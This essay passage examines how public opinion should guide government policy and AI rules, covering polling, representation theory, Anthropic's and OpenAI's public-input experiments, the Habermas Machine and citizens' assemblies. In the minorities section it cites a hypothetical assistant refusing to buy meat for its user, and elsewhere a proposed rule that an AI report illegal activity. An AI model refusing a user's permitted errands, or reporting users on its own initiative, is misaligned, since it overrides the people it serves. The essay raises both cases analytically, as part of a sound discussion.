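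To see how averaging works, suppose that 300 people in a sample of 1,000 have real opinions, 240 for a policy and 60 against, and the other 700 guess. The guesses split roughly 350 to 350, so the poll shows about 59% in favour, and a repeat next month will show nearly the same. The poll correctly shows which side leads among people with real opinions, but it understates that lead, which is 80% to 20%.

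The example also shows that a stable poll can come from a public that is mostly guessing. Lopsided results are better evidence of real opinion. When Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards for AI, only 9% were opposed, so if guessers split evenly, they made up at most 18% of the sample. (There could be more of them if people who guess tend to say yes.)

People's errors cancel out in a poll only if they are random. Althaus argues in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that political knowledge is so unevenly spread that polls can reflect some groups' views more than others'. If most of the people who would lose from a tax bill misunderstand it in the same way, polling more people won't correct the mistake.

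A stable opinion also doesn't necessarily reflect someone's values. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, used two surveys that followed more than 22,000 people over time. Opinions that matched a person's party usually lasted, even when they conflicted with basic values such as compassion for others. Opinions that fitted the person's values but not the party's position were less stable. A government that follows these stable opinions may partly be following party leaders, though people may have good reasons to trust a party that shares their values. John Zaller, who helped develop the theory that elites shape public opinion, later wrote that he had given too little weight to opinions elites can't easily shape, which people may struggle to express in a survey.

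### What voters get wrong

Achen and Bartels (2016), in *Democracy for realists*, argue that voters are also poor judges of what governments have done. They estimate that Al Gore lost seven states in the 2000 presidential election because voters blamed the party in power for droughts and floods. Voters judge a president's economic record mainly by the months before the election. In a 1996 survey, most Republicans believed that the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, although it had fallen by more than half. Moderately well-informed Republicans were further from the truth than the least informed, apparently because they knew just enough to tell what their side was supposed to believe.

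Their most famous and most disputed example is their report that New Jersey beach towns punished President Woodrow Wilson for a series of shark attacks in 1916. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall checked every fatal shark attack in American history against election results from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. They also found that the New Jersey result shrank when they corrected errors or analysed the data differently. Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks generally influence elections; their wider argument doesn't depend on the New Jersey example.

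Most of this evidence is about whether elections control governments well, not whether policy should match opinion. A voter who blames a president for a drought may still have a sensible view of the minimum wage. The mistake about the deficit matters more here, because someone who wrongly thinks the deficit is growing may support spending cuts for that reason.

Achen and Bartels think that ordinary people's interests count in politics only when strong organizations, such as unions and neighbourhood associations, fight for them. They also regard unequal political power as one of the worst faults of modern democracies, and they don't conclude that officials should feel freer to ignore the public.

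### Delegates and trustees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a long dispute over whether representatives should be delegates, who do what their constituents want, or trustees, who do what they judge best. The classic defence of trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in 1774 just after the city elected him to Parliament. Burke told the voters that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and would betray them if he sacrificed that judgement to their opinion. He argued that laws should come out of discussion, so it made no sense for people 300 miles away to settle the matter before the debate began. He added that a member of Parliament served the whole nation, and should oppose a local demand that would harm everyone else.

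Burke kept his word, on Irish trade among other things, and became so unpopular in Bristol that he couldn't win there in 1780. He withdrew, and his patron, Lord Rockingham, gave him a safe seat elsewhere, so Bristol's voters could get rid of their trustee without being able to remove him from Parliament.

Burke's theory lets any politician who ignores the voters claim to know better. Hanna Pitkin offered a way to test that claim in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She starts from the idea that representing people means making them "present again", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Representatives must act in people's interest while remaining answerable to them. They may go against people's wishes only if they have a good reason based on those people's own interests and can explain it to them. For example, a senator may block a popular spending bill because it would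 cause inflation, but not to please a donor.

On Pitkin's account, policy should usually agree with public opinion, and a long disagreement needs to be justified. This is a better standard than congruence but much harder to measure, because researchers would have to judge how good the justifications are.

### Minorities and rights

Constitutions are designed to create some gaps between policy and opinion. In 1964 about 65% of California's voters approved Proposition 14, which allowed property owners to refuse to sell or rent a home to someone because of their race. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1967. A study of congruence would count that ruling as a failure to follow the majority.

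Rights limit what a majority may do to people, but they leave most policy open, and majority opinion can still be the standard there. Rights therefore don't excuse every gap between policy and public opinion. For example, a legislature that blocks a popular increase in the minimum wage isn't protecting anyone from persecution. Courts can also use constitutional limits against people who need protection, as the US Supreme Court did in 1918 when it struck down a federal law against child labour.

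A minority's position also depends on whether its members have alternatives to an AI system. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) gives the example of a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Users who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to the shop, aren't being coerced. They might be if everyone had to use that assistant to buy food. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all have the same values.

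Governments are often monopolies. Someone who objects to the rules built into a state's benefits system can't claim the same benefit from another state. A majority that sets the rules for government AI therefore has more power over minorities than customers do when they influence one of several competing chatbots. Requiring everyone affected to agree wouldn't solve this, because Steingrüber and Baum note that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate an AI at all.

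### Why equal influence matters

Burke's theory can justify a government that overrules the public, but not one that overrules only the poor, because a trustee is supposed to consider everyone's interests. This makes the income gap harder to defend than the policy gap. Affluent people know more about politics on average, and a defender might argue that they deserve more influence for that reason. But an accountant who reads the news every day may know little about living on the minimum wage, and may gain from keeping it low.

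Another defence is that unequal influence does no harm when everyone wants the same things. Page and Shapiro recount that James Mill relied on this kind of coincidental representation in 1820. He argued that women didn't need the vote because their interests were included in those of their husbands or fathers.

Mill was wrong about the facts, since local governments in the United States spent more on public health soon after women could vote. But even if women had already been getting every policy they wanted, they would have had no protection if men changed their minds. Gilens raises the same worry about people who get the policies they want only by coincidence. The law would also have treated women's judgement as worthless. This objection would hold even if men and women always agreed, though it will persuade only people who think equal standing matters apart from its results.

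### Who are the governed?

Even equal influence among voters leaves out people who aren't voters. Suppose a country of 50 million adults uses AI to run the dams on a river it shares with a neighbour. Its government orders the AI to hold back water in the dry season to generate more cheap electricity later. At home, 70% of adults support the policy. Downstream, 60 million adults lose part of their harvest and oppose the policy.

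| Whose views count | In favour | Opposed | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at home | 35 million | 15 million | 70% |
| Adults at home and those harmed downstream | 35 million | 75 million | 32% |

The studies of responsiveness would record this as a success, but the policy harms more people than it pleases.

Giving everyone a vote on everything that affects them would cause other problems. A large country could outvote a small neighbour on the neighbour's own taxes, just because those taxes affect trade. Some philosophers therefore give a say only to people who must obey the resulting laws. The farmers would then have to rely on their own government to bargain for them, which wouldn't help much if it were the weaker of the two. A more modest rule would give foreigners no vote but protect them as a constitution protects a minority, so that no majority could authorize serious harm to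 them.

Children must obey the law but can't vote on it. Adults who claim to speak for them are making the same argument James Mill made about men speaking for women. The argument is more convincing for children, because young children can't yet judge policy and will get the vote later. Future generations will never be able to vote on what governments decide today. Nobody can poll them either, and today's decisions will partly determine what they want.

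### When the effects are worldwide and lasting

Most of what governments do mainly affects people who can vote them out. In the thermostat model, these people notice that policy has gone too far and ask for less of it. But in the dam example, the people who notice live in another country and can't vote the government out. The more responsive the government is to its own voters, the longer it will keep holding back the water.

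AI could make this more common. People in a hundred countries may use a model whose limits one government has set, and governments build military and hacking systems largely to use against foreigners.

Long-lasting effects create a similar problem within one country. Page and Shapiro found that opinion is usually steady from one year to the next, but that it sometimes changes by 20 or 30 points, mostly over many years. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s. Opinion is steady enough to guide an annual budget, but not to settle the goals of an AI system that nobody can change for 50 years. About 130 million babies are born each year, so 60 years after a decision, nearly as many people would have been born since as were alive when it was made. Later generations should therefore be able to undo even a very popular decision about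 AI.

### What an institution can add to a poll

Althaus distinguishes between collective preferences, which polls reveal, and collective decisions, which elections produce and which are binding. Polls have the advantage of including people who don't vote. Bill Clinton won the presidency in 1992 with 43% of the vote on a 55% turnout, or the support of about 24% of eligible adults. But an institution that works well can supply four things that a poll can't:

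- Legislators can deliberate before they decide. They could hear from the farmers downstream and change the plan so that the dams release water at planting time. Someone answering a poll can only accept or reject the plan in the question.
- Ministers and judges can give reasons. If a minister says that the dams must hold back water to prevent blackouts, engineers can check whether that is true. A figure of 70% doesn't come with a reason that anyone can check.
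- People can appeal. If a benefits office marks a claimant absent for arriving four minutes late, a tribunal can look at that one case. Polls ask about policies in general, and a policy can be popular while it treats a particular person unfairly.
- Voters and legislators can reverse a decision. A later poll may show that most people regret a policy, but somebody with the authority to repeal it must do so, and any AI that carries it out must then stop.

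## Could AI take its direction from the public instead?

Several projects have shown that it is practical for members of the public to help write the rules an AI follows. But no major developer has let the public make a binding decision about its models, and governments can ignore a citizens' assembly almost as easily as a poll. So far, these methods have been better at finding out what people want than at getting developers or governments to act on it.

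### Letting the public write the rules

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements about an issue and add their own.

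Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then got a score:

Score = Share of Group A who agree × Share of Group B who agree

Statements needed about 0.72 to enter the constitution. Two invented statements show the effect, if Group A has two thirds of the participants:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Included? |
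|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 70% | 87% | 0.67 | No |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

X is slightly more popular overall, but it fails because too few people in the smaller group support it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because either group could keep a statement out, though a minority too small or scattered to form its own group had no such protection.

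Anthropic trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well at language and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of either conservative or liberal Americans. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. The participants had asked for impartiality, so answers less like their own may have been closer to what they wanted. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

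The researchers also controlled much of the agenda. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and they deleted or reworded submissions that were repetitive, offensive, unclear or irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything. Many AI agents can now send emails, so a new vote would have to include that statement.

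Matching the population on income didn't guarantee poorer people an equal say. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced low-quality data. If familiarity with new technology rises with income, the poorer participants were less typical of poor Americans than the richer ones were of rich Americans.

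In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri complains that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 doesn't mention the experiment and includes none of its lessons. The second claim is too strong, because the 2026 document also includes guidance for Claude to be even-handed on political questions. But Anthropic's staff may have wanted that anyway, in which case it would show congruence with the public's views but not responsiveness to them.

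### Asking people to judge responses

OpenAI has asked people to judge an AI's responses rather than write principles. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible responses to prompts on contested subjects. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may reflect the model's earlier training on data about human preferences, not support for the rules.

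Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff turned some into proposed changes, then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. They said public input was less likely to change the rules with the most authority.

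The participants had to read English. English readers in India or Kenya are likely to be richer and better educated than most people there, so a sample that covers many countries can still leave out most of their poor people.

The same participants could also write down what a good response should do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 of these criteria, some of them drafted in advance, and shortlisted up to four compatible ones for each prompt. In one prompt, a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Some participants wanted the AI to object on moral grounds, while others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. The shortlist includes neither request. It tells the AI to warn the manager about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business benefits of women leaders and avoid encouraging job adverts aimed only at men.

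Those instructions are sensible, but they leave out the point on which people disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. In a later test with 982 people, participants preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What developers do in 2026

Staff still have the final say over both companies' rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers and list several Claude models as authors. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with clergy, philosophers and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI (*Public Benefit Report*, 2026). The survey left out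 everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people whose jobs or benefits may depend on how someone else uses it.

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one source of changes, alongside problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. The company says many changes have come from public feedback. This is some evidence that OpenAI responds to the public, though the company decides which feedback to act on.

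### AI as a mediator

People who take a survey alone don't have to answer anyone else's arguments. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help groups find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. It works in five steps:

1. About five people each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
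2. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick a winner.
4. The participants read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The models use the criticisms to draft and choose a new statement.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with a cash incentive to write well, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also gave critics in the minority more weight than their share of the group, so the machine wasn't simply restating the majority view. A further trial with about 200 people, recruited to resemble the British population,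 had similar results.

But a group can agree on a statement because it is vague. The machine also doesn't check facts, so five people who share a false belief may all endorse a statement that repeats it. Tessler and colleagues chose the questions, and no government had promised to act on the answers.

Some people may not want an AI mediator. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. People who were more positive about AI minded less. If richer people are also more comfortable with AI, replacing human mediators could widen the gap in participation between richer and poorer people.

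AI can at least make large consultations easier to run. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used the online platform Polis to cast more than a million votes on ideas for the area's future. Google's AI tools summarized the results. Because anyone could take part, the organizers reached far more people than a typical survey does, but they couldn't ensure that the participants were representative.

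### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lot, who hear from experts and discuss an issue before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–17 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. They spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all cases, and 64% voted to allow it for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, about 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban, and later that year parliament legalized abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

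Parliament chose the assembly's topic, and voters made the final decision to change the constitution. Polls had shown growing support for reform, so the ban might have ended without the assembly. But politicians had avoided the issue for years, and the assembly's vote gave them evidence that people who had studied it closely wanted a large change.

Climate Assembly UK had much less effect on policy. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it, and its 108 members reported in 2020. Four in five members supported taxes that rise as people fly more often and further. The government didn't introduce a tax on frequent flyers. In 2021 it announced that it would halve the tax on domestic flights, although it also decided to raise the tax on the longest flights. The committees had no power to make ministers follow the assembly's report.

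The organizers tried to include poorer people. They sent invitations to 30,000 households, a fifth of them in the most deprived areas, because people there reply less often. About 1,750 people volunteered, and the organizers chose a group that matched the population in education, age, ethnicity, views on climate change and other traits. They also paid members for each weekend. These measures make an assembly far more representative than a parliament, but people who volunteer may still differ from those who don't.

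Better-off members may also dominate once the discussion starts. In American mock juries in the 1950s, Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues found that people with higher-status jobs talked more and had more influence. Facilitators can limit this by making sure everyone speaks. The Habermas Machine may help too, because everyone writes in private, though it could still favour people who write well.

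### Combining what people want

Even a perfectly representative group can have inconsistent preferences. Suppose three people must decide what a government's AI should do when it finds a mistake on a benefits form. It could fix the mistake, ask the claimant about it, or report it to an investigator.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fix | Ask | Report |
| Ben | Ask | Report | Fix |
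| Cara | Report | Fix | Ask |

This is Condorcet's circle again: majorities prefer fixing to asking, asking to reporting, and reporting to fixing. An official who knew everyone's preferences could therefore get any of the three results from fair majority votes by choosing their order. If the group first votes between fixing and asking, fixing wins but then loses to reporting. Starting with asking and reporting makes fixing the final winner, and starting with reporting and fixing makes asking the final winner.

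Anthropic's experiment avoided voting cycles by having people vote on each statement separately. But separate votes can approve principles that conflict, such as being as helpful as possible and never causing offence. Huang and colleagues left the harder task of deciding between conflicting principles to the model rather than the public.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want developers to face such choices openly. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, and treat the AI itself as a voting rule:

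Response = f(Request, Preferences of group 1, ..., Preferences of group n)

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by the conditions they meet. One condition, called participation, is that a group should never get a worse result by stating its preferences than by staying silent. An AI will rarely meet such a condition every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often it does. With ten groups and 200 requests, there are 2,000 cases. If in 60 of them the group gets a worse result by stating its preferences, the AI scores 97%.

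They warn that some scores can mislead. An AI that ignores everyone treats all groups equally, so it passes a test of equal treatment. They therefore also recommend comparing the AI's responses with and without public input. If most groups prefer the responses made without it, the consultation has made things worse.

Another of their conditions is that a group with 20% of the people should be able to influence at least 20% of the decisions. This could make the gap in influence between rich and poor much easier to measure in an AI than in a legislature. Gilens and his critics can't rerun Congress with different opinions among the poor, but an engineer can run an AI twice on the same request and change only the poorer group's stated preferences. If the response never changes, the group has no influence, even if its opinions usually match those of the rich. The test would cover only the preferences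 that reach the AI, and a company or ministry could still filter them first.

Bachmann and colleagues also think the public should have a say before training begins, including on whether to build a system. For numerical limits they suggest using the median, or middle answer, because exaggerating has little effect on it. Suppose five groups are asked for the highest rate of false accusations they would accept from an AI that looks for benefit fraud, and they answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The median is 1% and the average is 2.7%. If the last group says 50% instead to get its way, the average rises to 10.7%, but the median stays at 1%.

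Bachmann and colleagues' proposal is still theoretical. They don't specify which groups count or how much weight each should get, and these choices could matter more than the voting rule. They think the public should make these choices too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but someone would first have to decide who sits on that council.

### How much power does the public get?

Aviv Ovadya and his colleagues developed the Democracy Levels framework to grade how much decision-making power an organization gives to a democratic process. At the lowest level, a company or government decides alone. At the next level, it consults people but can ignore what they say. At higher levels the public's decisions are binding, and near the top people also choose which issues to decide and how the process itself works. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't specify which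 decisions about AI the public should make.

Two questions help to place a process on this scale.

| Process | Who chose the issue? | Who could reject the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The researchers, though participants proposed rules | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Habermas Machine experiments | The researchers | No one had agreed to act on it |
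| Ireland's assembly on abortion | Parliament | Parliament and voters |
| Climate Assembly UK | Parliamentary committees | The government |
| East Belgium's citizens' council | Citizens chosen by lot | The regional parliament, after giving reasons |

The last row is about a German-speaking region of Belgium with fewer than 80,000 people. Since 2019 it has had a permanent citizens' council, which chooses topics and sets up assemblies to study them. The regional parliament still makes the decisions, but it must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any it rejects, whereas the British government didn't have to respond to Climate Assembly UK.

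Giving the public more power isn't always better. The people in OpenAI's study judged responses one at a time, and the company says they didn't weigh conflicts between principles, such as the one between adults' freedom to read erotica and children's safety. Making their rankings binding would have given power to opinions that nobody had asked them to reconcile. People should have time to deal with such conflicts before their decisions become binding.

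### Can a consultation have authority?

People who take part in a company's consultation can't replace its board if it ignores them, the way voters can replace a legislature. Abiri therefore argues that being open about an AI's rules doesn't give a company democratic authority to write them. Consulting a thousand well-chosen people doesn't give it that authority either, because the rest of the public never authorized them to decide.

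Industry bodies have the same weakness. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a joint organization to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. The companies compare it to the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but it lacks the government agency that oversees the stockbrokers' body. Austin is just as critical of the White House, which has relied on private meetings and a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

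The objection is right about who should make final decisions, but consultations can be useful without replacing elected institutions. Ireland's assembly had no power to change the law, but it informed a parliament and a referendum that did. A legislature could ask an assembly to weigh the conflicts in a proposed AI law before voting on it. It could also require government agencies to publish what the public said about an AI's rules and explain where the rules depart from it. Such requirements would be harder to apply to private developers in the United States. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) warns that regulating the contents of AI constitutions runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

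Some issues are too international for one country's legislature to settle. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies. It argues that the companies and the American and Chinese governments would all be better off if everyone slowed down, but each fears the others will keep racing. Inspectors could check whether they were slowing down, but a rival government may not trust inspectors the companies hired. An independent assembly might be more credible. But China would have to let its citizens speak freely in the assembly, and neither government would be obliged to follow its advice.

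A government that treats recommendations as advice can also reintroduce the income gap, even if everyone in the assembly had equal influence. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations, and affluent people like ten of them. A government that adopts eight of those ten and only two of the other ten can truthfully say it accepted half of what the public asked for. Requiring the government to explain each rejection, as East Belgium does, would at least make that pattern easier to see.
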